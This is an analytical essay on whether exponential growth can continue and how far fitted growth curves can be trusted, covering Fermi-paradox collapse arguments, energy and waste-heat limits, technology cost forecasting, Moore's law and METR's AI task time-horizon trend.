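Answering the Fermi question with self-destruction requires an even stronger claim. If 1,000 civilisations have arisen in the Galaxy and each has a 99% chance of destroying itself, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance that none survives, each would need a 99.93% chance of failure. Peter Russell accepts a failure rate this high because he thinks the process has no exceptions, but the evidence for it comes from a single civilisation that has not yet failed.

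Peter Russell's account of a civilisation's last decades also weakens his explanation of why we see no others. In *The Exponential Explosion*, he expects breakthrough and breakdown to arrive together, with technology "beyond our dreams" in a collapsing world. A civilisation with such technology might well be able to launch interstellar probes before it ended. If the probes could copy themselves, they could spread through the Galaxy long after their makers had gone. An early end explains why we see no other civilisations only if it comes before they can launch such probes, and faster innovation would bring the probes sooner.

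### When growth levels off

In reply to the objection that all growth levels off, Peter Russell argues that a limit on the overall rate of change would stop only the acceleration. He compares this to a car at top speed, which is still travelling fast, and he calls such an ultra-fast world hardly sustainable.

The comparison correctly distinguishes speed from acceleration, but it does not support his conclusion. In *Blind Spot*, he says that the limit would come from how much change human, social and planetary systems can tolerate, and that acceleration would slow as the rate of change approached that limit. If so, the rate would settle at or below the limit, and the systems would not break. Likewise, his wheel breaks because something keeps driving it faster, whereas a wheel that turns steadily below its breaking speed can run for a very long time. A constant rate of change could still do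 damage that builds up over the years, as pollution does, but the cause would then be accumulation rather than acceleration.

Population is the best test so far of how growth ends. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Haqq-Misra and Baum cited a projection that population would peak at around 9 billion in about 2075, while the United Nations' 2024 projection puts the peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Most of the slowdown came from families having fewer children as they became richer, not from famine or disease, so growth can slow for reasons other than a shortage.

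Peter Russell welcomes the slowdown in population growth but answers that demand for resources continues to rise, because more and more people want to live as people in rich countries do. This is a fair reply about resources, but it doesn't defend his general claim that nothing can interrupt an accelerating trend, because population growth was one of his main examples.

A civilisation can still crash if it learns too late that it is near the ceiling. Ecologists represent this by adding a delay of D years to the logistic equation:

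dN/dt = rN(1 − N(t − D)/K)

Growth now depends on how crowded the environment was D years ago. If rD is below about 0.37, N approaches K smoothly. If rD is between 0.37 and 1.57, N overshoots K and then settles down. Above 1.57, it goes through repeated booms and crashes. The delay that causes trouble is shorter when growth is faster:

| Growth rate | Overshoot if the delay exceeds | Repeated crashes if the delay exceeds |
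|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37 years | 157 years |
| 2% | 18 years | 79 years |
| 5% | 7 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 4 years | 16 years |

This is probably the best mathematical case for Peter Russell's argument. Carbon dioxide warms the climate for centuries after its release, and governments often take decades to respond to a danger, so delays of this length are realistic. But the danger depends on the growth rate multiplied by the delay, so even growth at a constant percentage rate can be dangerous. A civilisation can also reduce the danger without slowing innovation, by monitoring its environment and responding earlier.

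In this equation the population can recover after each crash, because K stays the same. If overuse permanently damages the environment, K falls and the population can only recover to a lower level. Haqq-Misra and Baum cite Easter Island, where they say resource depletion caused or contributed to a major decline. Ancient DNA from the islanders has since cast doubt on whether the decline happened. Haqq-Misra and Baum also cite many documented cases of populations that managed their resources sustainably over long periods.

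### Energy, stocks and waste heat

Energy use is the clearest case of a physical limit, because one can calculate when exponential growth would reach it. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (2 × 10¹³ watts). The sunlight that strikes the Earth amounts to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is nearly 8,700 times as much. At 2% growth a year, the time needed to reach it is

ln(8,700)/ln(1.02) ≈ 460 years.

Reaching the Sun's total output would take about 1,540 years, slightly less than the earlier estimate of 1,600, which started from half as much energy.

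Heat becomes a problem long before energy use equals the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so if waste heat equals a fraction x of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, the Earth's temperature rises by a factor of roughly (1 + x)^(1/4). The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight reaching it, and its average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C.

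| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Years from now at 1% growth | Years from now at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016% (today) | 0.01 °C | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.7 °C | 410 | 210 |
| 10% | 7 °C | 640 | 320 |
| 100% | 54 °C | 880 | 440 |

These figures are rough and leave out feedbacks such as the extra water vapor in warmer air, which would increase the warming. They also exclude warming from greenhouse gases, which is a much larger problem today.

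Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam reach a similar result in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024). They model Earth-like planets on which energy use grows exponentially, and find that if it grows by about 1% a year, the planets become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Switching to clean fuel doesn't avoid this, since even fusion reactors produce heat. A civilisation adds almost no heat if it only captures sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but then its energy use cannot exceed that sunlight.

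Moving industry into space would avoid overheating the planet, but expansion to other stars would not sustain exponential growth for long. If a civilisation spreads from its home star at a constant speed, the volume it has reached grows as the cube of time, so its annual growth rate after t years is 3/t. This falls below 2% after 150 years, whatever the speed. Dale Russell's way of escaping an environment can therefore raise the limit on growth enormously, but not remove it.

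Fuels and minerals involve a different calculation, because they are stocks and sunlight is a flow. Peter Russell says that we consume oil a million times faster than nature laid it down. This shows that nature cannot replace the oil in time, but not when it will run out. If a stock would last S years at today's rate of use, and use grows at rate r, the stock lasts

ln(1 + rS)/r

years. At 2% growth, a 1,000-year supply is gone after about 150 years, and a supply ten times larger after about 265. New discoveries therefore help surprisingly little while consumption keeps growing exponentially. Metals are a milder case than oil, because people can recycle them.

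All of these limits apply to the use of energy and materials, and technology can improve without using more of either. Energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979, as Corbet noted, while productivity has continued to rise. Peter Russell warns that 3% annual growth in a nation's wealth has a devastating effect on the planet when it compounds over a hundred years. Wealth would grow 19-fold in that time, but the damage depends on how much energy and material each unit of wealth requires. If that requirement fell by 3% a year, total use would stay roughly constant. This could happen, but rich countries have rarely sustained such a fast decline for long.

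### Four models

Several authors have used limits like these to explain why we see no other civilisations. Besides Haqq-Misra and Baum's argument, *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"* (Savitch, Frank and colleagues, 2021) presents a climate model, and *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* presents a theory of crises. Another idea comes from Karl Schroeder's science fiction novel *Permanence* (2002).

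| Model | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Haqq-Misra and Baum | Other civilisations face the same resource limits as ours | Fast-growing civilisations slow down or collapse, and slow-growing ones may exist |
| Savitch and colleagues | Energy comes from burning fuel, and nobody responds to the warming | Warming can stop population growth early |
| *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* | Growth is faster than exponential, and innovation takes time | Civilisations burn out or choose to stop growing |
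| *Permanence* | Intelligence is useful only until a species is well adapted | Intelligence disappears |

Haqq-Misra and Baum draw the most cautious conclusion, arguing in their sustainability solution only that exponential growth may not last for any civilisation. The absence of visitors then rules out only civilisations that keep expanding exponentially. Slow-growing ones may not have reached us yet. Others may have spread through the Galaxy and then collapsed, possibly leaving survivors or automatic transmitters. Haqq-Misra and Baum therefore favour a search for alien probes in the Solar System, where an object of 1 to 10 metres could easily have gone unnoticed.

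However, Haqq-Misra and Baum overstate how much the Fermi question depends on exponential growth. They quote an older calculation by Michael Hart, in which a frontier of colonies expands at a tenth of the speed of light and crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. A frontier that moves at a constant speed is not growing exponentially. Even if it moved a thousand times more slowly, it would need only 650 million years, and the Galaxy's disk is about 10 billion years old. Slower growth alone would explain the absence of visitors only if expansion were extremely slow or stopped altogether. Haqq-Misra and Baum mention some reasons why it might stop, including that colonisation might die out after a finite number of colonies.

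Savitch and colleagues ask whether a civilisation on another planet would cause its own climate crisis. Their population N grows according to

dN/dt = min[NR₊, R₀(N_max − N)] − NR₋

where R₀ is the growth rate before industrialisation and N_max is the largest population the planet can feed. R₊ is the growth rate with technology, which rises with the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, because they use carbon dioxide as a measure of how much fuel the civilisation has learned to burn. R₋ is the harm from warming. It equals R₀ times the square of the warming divided by ΔT, the temperature change that the civilisation can tolerate. The "min" means that growth follows whichever of the two terms is smaller. Carbon dioxide increases in proportion to the population, and nothing removes it.

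The researchers started the model in 1820 with 1.29 billion people and set ΔT at 5 °C. With suitable values for death rates and emissions per person, the model closely follows the Earth's population and temperature up to the present. Because they adjusted these values to fit the same data, the match shows that the model can describe the past but does not test it independently. They then varied the planet's orbit and original carbon dioxide level, and found that warming cuts population growth short over a significant part of the range.

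The eventual decline is built into the model. As long as anyone is alive, carbon dioxide rises and the planet gets warmer, so the temperature can stabilise only when the population reaches zero. The model does derive the timing, and in particular whether warming stops growth before the population gets near N_max. This depends mainly on how quickly a full-sized population would heat the planet compared with how quickly the population grows. Savitch and colleagues leave the civilisation's response to future work. An earlier model by some of the same authors allowed three outcomes: a lasting steady state, a boom followed by a partial die-off, and a complete collapse.

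A simple case shows how fast the decline would be. Suppose the population adjusts quickly, the climate changes slowly, and each ton of carbon dioxide causes the same warming. The population then stays close to N_max/(1 + x²), where x is the warming divided by ΔT. If a population of N_max would take Y years to warm the planet by ΔT, the warming reaches x after

(x + x³/3)Y

years. With Y equal to 100, the population falls to half of N_max after 133 years, a fifth after 467 and a tenth after 1,200. This is a long decline and not the sudden breakdown that Peter Russell expects, because fewer people produce less carbon dioxide. The formula is only a rough guide to the Earth, where warming in the fitted model is not slow compared with population growth.

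The model's other weakness is that technology always raises the birth rate in it, whereas births on Earth fell as incomes rose. The modelled population stops growing only when it runs short of room or the heat kills enough people, so the model overstates the danger from population growth. It also does not cover civilisations that use energy without burning fuel.

*Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* comes closer to Peter Russell's argument. It builds on research showing that a city's productivity and energy use grow faster than its population, so demand grows hyperbolically. An innovation can postpone the date at which demand would become infinite, but growth then resumes from a larger size, so the next deadline arrives sooner. If the deadlines are 40, 20, 10 and 5 years apart and each innovation takes 8 years, the fourth innovation comes too late. The paper proposes that a global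 civilisation behaves like one enormous city and eventually reaches this point, which it calls burnout.

Peter Russell's own premises suggest how a civilisation could avoid burnout. He expects innovations to come ever faster, and if the time each one takes fell as quickly as the time available, a civilisation would never miss a deadline. The growth record is also less alarming than the theory suggests. World product has fallen well behind the hyperbolic curve that Roodman fitted to its history, so for now the deadlines are moving away. The research on cities mostly compares large cities with small ones, and no such comparison is possible for the single global civilisation.

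The paper calls the alternative to burnout "homeostatic awakening". A civilisation that understands where its growth is leading may decide to put stability and well-being ahead of expansion. It would then have no wish to colonise the Galaxy and would be hard to detect. The paper argues that the Fermi question seems paradoxical only because people assume that energy and knowledge will keep growing as they have in the past. This contradicts Peter Russell's claim that no change of values could stop the acceleration. Neither side has much evidence, because no civilisation as large as ours has yet tried to stop growing. An awakening would have to last for millions of years and spread to nearly every group within a civilisation, since a single group that kept expanding could still fill the Galaxy.

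In the novel *Permanence*, intelligence disappears for the opposite reason. Characters argue that thinking and toolmaking are temporary aids for a species that is not yet well adapted. They say people once had to think hard about how to throw a spear, and their descendants evolved to throw without thinking. Given enough time, a species might evolve to do everything it needs without thinking, and natural selection would no longer maintain its intelligence. The idea has some biological support, since cave fish have lost their eyes in the dark and a large brain uses a lot of energy.

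Such an adaptation requires an environment that stays much the same while the species evolves, probably for hundreds of thousands of years or more. *Permanence* and Peter Russell's argument therefore cannot both describe the same civilisation. If technology changes the world ever faster, no species has time to become so well adapted that it can do without thinking. Intelligence could fade this way only after the acceleration had stopped and the civilisation had survived the end of its growth.

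## What a fitted growth curve can and cannot predict

People usually judge when growth will stop by fitting a curve to the growth so far and extending it. A curve that fits well can still forecast badly, because the data may contain almost no information about the part where growth stops.

### Why early data do not reveal a ceiling

A logistic curve with ceiling K initially follows an exponential, then falls below it. When the curve reaches level N, it is below the exponential by a fraction N/K of the exponential's value. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below. About three doubling times later, it reaches half the ceiling, and the exponential is twice as high as the curve.

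| Level as a share of the ceiling | Exponential too high by a factor of | Doubling times since the 10% mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | −3.5 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.8 |

A shortfall of 10% is hard to see in real data. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compiles cost records for 66 technologies. In those records, the yearly change in the price of a transistor typically differed from its average by about a quarter. The analyst also has to estimate the exponential from the same data, and a slightly lower growth rate will hide most of the shortfall.

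Suppose someone knows the original exponential exactly and measures the shortfall as 10%, give or take 5 percentage points. The ceiling could then be anywhere from 7 to 20 times the present level. If the margin is 10 points, there may be no ceiling.

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) find in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that solar and wind capacity has grown roughly exponentially for 40 years, with no significant departure so far. At present rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so the growth has to slow before then. Predicting this slowdown requires knowledge of energy demand, which the capacity curve does not show.

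A forecaster can be badly wrong about the height of a ceiling and still be roughly right about when exponential growth will reach it. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the levelling-off by only 3.3 doublings, since 2^3.3 is about 10. If solar capacity doubles every three years, it would level off in about 2046 instead of 2036 if the world needed ten times as much energy as expected.

Splitting a quantity into parts sometimes shows a limit that is not visible in the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power in this way. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. If both trends continue, the cost of wind electricity will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar power, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year, so the fitted curve has no floor.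 This may be because turbines have grown larger and harder to install, while solar panels have stayed much the same size.

### How errors grow

Even without a ceiling, a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the forecast. If the true doubling time is T and the forecaster uses T′, the forecast after t years is wrong by a factor of

2^(t/T′ − t/T)

Moore's law is usually quoted with a doubling time of either 18 months or two years. Forecasts based on these two rates differ by a factor of 3 after ten years, 10 after twenty and 100 after forty. They differ less on when a given level will be reached. A thousandfold improvement takes 15 years at the faster rate and 20 at the slower one.

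The growth rate depends on where the data start. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) compiled data on more than 4,400 rocket launches. The average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to under $3,900 in 2025. Over the whole period, costs fell by 21% each time the total payload launched doubled, but the drop per doubling was 17% during the Cold War and 44% afterwards.

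In Terzi and Nicoli's main scenario, payload grows by 13.3% a year and doubles 2.7 times by 2040. If the cost per kilogram falls with each doubling at the rate for the whole period, it will be about $2,000 in 2040. At the rate since the Cold War, it will be about $800. Terzi and Nicoli forecast $300, which implies a fall of about 61% per doubling, presumably because their forecast relies on the most recent and steepest part of the record.

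The choice of measure also matters. Terzi and Nicoli found that costs within a single family of rockets fell by only about 6% per doubling. Most of the decline in the average cost over the past three decades came from customers moving to cheaper rockets. Those savings could run out once nearly everyone uses the cheapest rocket.

Many growth curves, including Dale Russell's, follow record-holders. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million listings of electronic components to examine how records advance. They defined the frontier of a capability, such as the speed of a memory chip, as the level that only the best 1% of a year's products reach. For the 29 capabilities they studied most closely, 78% of episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. The median share of products near the frontier was only 1.5%.

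When growth comes in jumps, a fitted rate is sensitive to the first and last years of the series. If a record quadruples every ten years and stays flat in between, it doubles every five years on average. But a 21-year series can contain three jumps, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 years, and a 19-year series can contain just one, which gives 9.5 years. M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested, for 204 capabilities, whether information about the surrounding products and manufacturers helps to predict the next jump, and found that it does not.

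### An origin of life before the Earth

Sharov's fit to genome sizes, which placed the origin of life some 10 billion years ago, is an extreme case of extending a curve. His data consist of five groups of organisms:

| Group | First appeared (billion years ago) | Functional genome (base pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus) | 3.5 | 500,000 |
| Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | about 2 | 2.9 million |
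| Worms | 1 | 73 million |
| Fish | 0.5 | 130 million |
| Mammals | about 0.1 | 480 million |

*Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) develops the argument further. It gives a doubling time of 376 million years and extends the fitted line back to a genome of one base pair, the smallest possible, 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. The doubling time and the date do not quite agree. The line has about 29 doublings between one base pair and the present, which would take 10.8 billion years at that pace. A date of 9.7 billion years corresponds to the doubling time of about 340 million years in Sharov's original fit.

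The larger problem is that little of the line rests on data. There are 10 doublings from prokaryotes to mammals and 19 from one base pair to the first prokaryotes, so about two-thirds of the growth happened before the first data point. If life began on Earth, those 19 doublings must have happened in the billion years or so before the first prokaryotes in the table. Each would have taken about 53 million years, roughly a sixth of the later doubling time.

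Sharov and Gordon argue that early evolution was, if anything, slower. The first living systems had no basic metabolism to supply them with organic molecules and no accurate way to copy long ones, so useful changes would have been rare. Sharov and Gordon attribute the exponential growth to positive feedback. For example, larger genomes provide more material for new genes, and a gene that improves copying benefits all the others. But they note that bacterial genomes doubled only about every 756 million years, so the rate evidently depends on the kind of organism. The biologists Eugene Koonin and Michael Galperin had proposed the opposite, that evolution was much faster at first because there was little competition, and extending a line through later organisms can't settle which view is right.

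Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014) also raised a statistical objection in *Earth before life*. An ordinary regression assumes that the dates are exact, but the date at which prokaryotes reached their present minimum genome size could be off by a billion years. Random errors in the dates make a fitted line flatter than the true one, so extending it back to one base pair gives too early a date. Correcting for a typical dating error of 500 million years makes the slope about 14% steeper and moves the best estimate to roughly 8.5 billion years ago. The 95% interval around the corrected line includes 4.5 billion years, the age of the Earth.

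This result shows that the data are consistent with an origin on Earth, but it doesn't make one likely, because the best-fitting line still starts billions of years too early. Correcting for dating errors would move that line's start to 4.5 billion years ago only if the typical error were about 1.8 billion years, half the period the data cover. The stronger criticism is that both calculations assume a constant growth rate for a period without data.

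Better data would not remove this difficulty. According to *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life*, David Juckett's *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends* reached the same conclusion as Sharov and Gordon from much larger data sets. Data from more organisms make the line more precise where there are fossils, but they cannot show what happened before the oldest fossils.

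### Two forecasts from the same milestones

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) fitted two curves to milestones in the history of the universe. He combined thirteen lists of milestones, from the Big Bang to the twentieth century, and grouped their 302 dates into 28 clusters. Nobody knows how to measure the complexity that an event such as the beginning of human speech added to the world, so Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all milestones were equally important, which makes the complexity each one added inversely proportional to the time until the next.

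He plotted this against the number of the milestone and fitted an exponential and a logistic curve. Both describe the past reasonably well, but they give opposite forecasts:

| Future interval | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13.4 years | 38 years |
| Second | 6.3 years | 45 years |
| Third | 3 years | 69 years |
| Fifth | 0.7 years | 245 years |
| Tenth | 5 days | 10,800 years |

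The exponential fit is exponential in the number of milestones but hyperbolic in time, because each interval is about 47% as long as the last and all future intervals together add up to about 25 years. Counted from the paper's publication, they end around 2027. Events comparable to the origin of speech should therefore be arriving in rapid succession by now, and they plainly are not. The logistic fit is harder to judge because whether anything since 2000 counts as a milestone is a matter of choice.

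Modis preferred the logistic curve because it fits somewhat better. But its turning point falls around 1990, at the end of the data, so the choice between the two forecasts depends largely on the last few milestones. Only two of the thirteen lists covered the twentieth century. Modis had compiled one himself and considered the other, by Carl Sagan, too distorted by its calendar format.

The main objection to the exercise is that people selected the milestones by hand. Critics had raised it against an earlier version, for which Modis and his colleagues chose 20 milestones in a brainstorming session. Using other people's lists removes Modis's bias but not the tendencies that the compilers shared. Anyone listing milestones from the Big Bang to the computer will choose events that lie closer together towards the present. If a compiler picks one event from 1,000 years ago, one from 500, one from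 250 and so on, the intervals halve each time whatever happened in history. Dale Russell's time axis creates a similar illusion.

*Empirical Evidence for a Law of Information Growth* (2001) fits a line to 13 events, from the Big Bang to digital computing, each about 4.6 times closer to the endpoint than the one before. The paper is unusually open about using its theory to choose the events, which involved culling some of the data. The last two events, printing and computing, fell on the line only after the endpoint was moved from 2000 to 2135. Modis's exponential fit converges more than a century earlier, although both describe much the same history.

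A curve that fits the past better may still forecast worse. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) compares several models of the price of Bitcoin. A model made of three successive S-curves fits the past best, but it is among the worst at long-range forecasting because it levels off just before the next wave. A single straight line on logarithmic axes fits less well but forecasts better. The price of one currency is weak evidence about technology, but the same problem can arise whenever a flexible model is fitted to the timing of past waves and has no way to predict new ones.

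### Testing forecasts on the past

Testing whether extrapolation works requires data that were not used in the fit. In hindcasting, researchers choose a past date, fit a rule only to data from before it, and compare the rule's forecast with what happened next. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using records spanning 10 to 39 years.

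They compared six rules for how costs fall. In a generalised Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, costs fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A third rule relates costs to yearly production. The other three are a delayed version of Wright's law and two combinations of the simpler rules.

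Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A combination of the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. The differences between the remaining rules were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies, so the accuracy of a forecast depended more on the technology than on the rule.

The two leading rules perform alike because production has usually grown exponentially too. If production doubles every four years, a cost that falls 20% with each doubling also falls at a constant rate of about 5% a year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that Wright's law is only slightly better and finds that the two rules usually err in the same direction. Agreement between them is therefore little extra reason to believe their forecasts.

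Farmer and Lafond worked out how far such forecasts are likely to miss. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, in which each year's change is the average change plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so the forecast starts from the latest cost and not from a line through all the data. If s is the typical size of a shock, m the number of past yearly changes used and h the number of years ahead, the average squared error of the logarithm is

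s² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The h inside the bracket comes from future shocks, which would cause errors even if the trend were known exactly. The h²/m comes from having estimated the trend from limited data. In this table, a technology has 20 years of data and a typical yearly shock of 10%:

| Years ahead | Part due to shocks (h) | Part due to the trend (h²/m) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
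| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | factor of 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | factor of 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | factor of 2 |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | factor of 3.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 500 | factor of 13 |

The two parts are equal when the forecast covers as long a period as the data. Beyond that, uncertainty about the trend is the larger part.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against more than 6,000 hindcasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with time much as predicted but were larger, because a good year tends to follow a good year. Allowing for this roughly doubles the squared error and gives a close match. (The assumption that shocks accumulate does not suit every series. orthonormal (2011), in *Why are certain trends so precisely exponential?*, points out that the American economy returned to its old growth line after the Great Depression.)

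Their forecast for solar panels can now be checked. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, so the forecast for 2023 was about $0.30. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual 2023 price at about $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or roughly $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The forecast was therefore too high, but well within the method's margin of error. Other methods have often done worse. Large climate-economy models greatly overestimated the future cost of renewables, while for decades expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

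The success rate still somewhat overstates how well the method forecasts. Farmer and Lafond tested it on 53 technologies after removing 13, including nuclear power, whose costs showed no clear decline over the full record. A forecaster at the start of the record would not have known which technologies to leave out.

### The record of Moore's law

Gordon Moore had only about six years of data in 1965, when the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and had reached about 60. He extended the trend by ten years and predicted 65,000 components by 1975, which was roughly right. In 1975 he lengthened his predicted doubling time to about two years.

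Nvidia's H100 processor, released in 2022 with 80 billion transistors, shows how much that revision mattered. Doubling every year from 1965 would have overestimated its transistor count by a factor of about 100 million, while doubling every two years from 1975 overestimates it by a factor of about ten. The actual doubling time from 1975 to 2022 was about 2.3 years. A tenfold error is remarkably small for a 47-year forecast.

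Predictions that the trend was about to end have done worse. In 1972, Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated from the physics of transistors that a square centimetre of silicon could hold 10 million to 100 million of them. The H100 has nearly 10 billion per square centimetre. In the 1980s, many engineers expected that light could not print details much smaller than a micrometre, but manufacturers later used it to print details smaller than 50 nanometres. In its 2015 roadmap, the industry predicted that shrinking transistors would no longer be economical after 2021, but denser generations of chips have appeared since.

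Most of these predictions correctly identified a limit of a particular design or manufacturing method, and engineers then changed the method. Hoeneisen and Mead's limit was 100 to 1,000 times too low, which is 7 to 10 doublings. Transistor density has doubled about every 2.7 years since the first microprocessor in 1971, so an error of that size moves the predicted date for reaching the limit by about two or three decades.

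Moore's law cannot continue indefinitely, because atoms have a fixed size. Earlier predictions of its limits were wrong, but expecting the next one to be wrong for that reason is itself an extrapolation.

### When extrapolation has worked

The successful forecasts mostly looked ahead no further than the data looked back. Moore's first forecast was an exception, since he predicted ten years ahead from six years of data. Farmer and Lafond's tests also include long forecasts from short records, though with wide margins of error. Their forecasts improved as they increased the data used from 4 years to 16. But a longer record helps only if the process has stayed the same. The launch data show a statistically detectable break in 2010, the year SpaceX introduced its Falcon 9 rocket, and the slower change in earlier decades is a poor guide to costs since then.

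A stable measure is just as important. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same product in every decade, but television sets get better, so a falling price per set understates the improvement. For computer chips, the growth rate depends on what one counts. The number of transistors on the largest processors doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2022, but part of that growth came from making the chips almost 70 times larger, so density doubled more slowly. In a 2011 comment on orthonormal's post, Carl Shulman noted that the speed at which computers carry out one instruction after another had abruptly begun improving more slowly. Someone who had defined Moore's law by that speed would have seen it break down years earlier.

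Extrapolation is also reliable only if the investment behind the trend continues. Moore's law kept its pace only because research spending rose many times over. A trend can stall when investment falls, as it did in spaceflight. Launch costs fell from about $87,000 per kilogram in 1960 to roughly $20,000 in the early 1970s, halving every five or six years. At that rate, they would have reached about $2,200 by 1990. But the Apollo programme ended, the United States retired its largest rocket, and costs stayed near $20,000 until the early 1990s.

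A fall in investment need not stop progress. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of production in the Second World War which indicates that extra demand lowers costs, but that a simple time trend predicts costs about equally well. They estimate that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if it keeps getting cheaper at the same yearly rate. If costs instead depend on cumulative production, and fewer new solar farms are built each year as plausible decarbonisation scenarios assume, they estimate $12 to $15.

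## Growth curves in forecasts of machine capability

Forecasts of AI capability rely heavily on one fitted exponential curve. Its data are harder to interpret than the records for solar panels or rockets, because AI capability has no physical unit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses the working time of skilled people as its unit. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and publishes new results in an online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

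### How METR builds a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable timing. AI systems then attempt each task six times. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve to the probability of success, which falls as tasks get longer:

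p = 1/(1 + (L/H)^b)

L is the length of the task, H is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the system succeeds half the time), and b describes how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the system succeeds on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as H and on 20% of tasks four times as long as H.

The 50% success rate is partly an average over easy and hard tasks of the same length. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

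METR plots the time horizons of leading systems on a log scale against their release dates and fits a straight line to get the doubling time. In 2025 it also tried linear and hyperbolic fits, but the exponential fitted much better. It does not use a logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown, and early data give almost no information about a ceiling.

A horizon of eight hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a system works alone. Systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't show that a system can do a day's work in any job, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. METR found that systems do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

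### Three doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time depends strongly on where the data start. The last two columns of the table extend each rate two years from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
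|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold | 1,600 hours |

Seventy hours is less than two weeks of full-time work, and 1,600 hours is most of a working year. The data behind the slowest rate include the fast recent years, so growth before 2023 must have been even slower.

The estimated growth rate also depends on which tasks are used. With the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would give 104-fold growth in two years instead of 300-fold. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

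The next record-holder was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. Extrapolating from 320 minutes gives a horizon of 6.9 hours at the slowest rate and 9.4 hours at the fastest. METR's estimate is about 12 hours, so both forecasts were too low.

METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, between the two estimates. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, the forecasts drop to 5.5 and 7.6 hours, and both are further off.

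Even so, this is weak evidence for the fastest rate. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which includes every forecast above. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Records also advance in jumps, so a test that ends on a jump favors the steepest line. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg gives later fits that include models up to April 2026, with doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, almost the same as before.

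*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) re-analysed METR's results, allowing for errors in the human timings, including failed attempts, which METR leaves out. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

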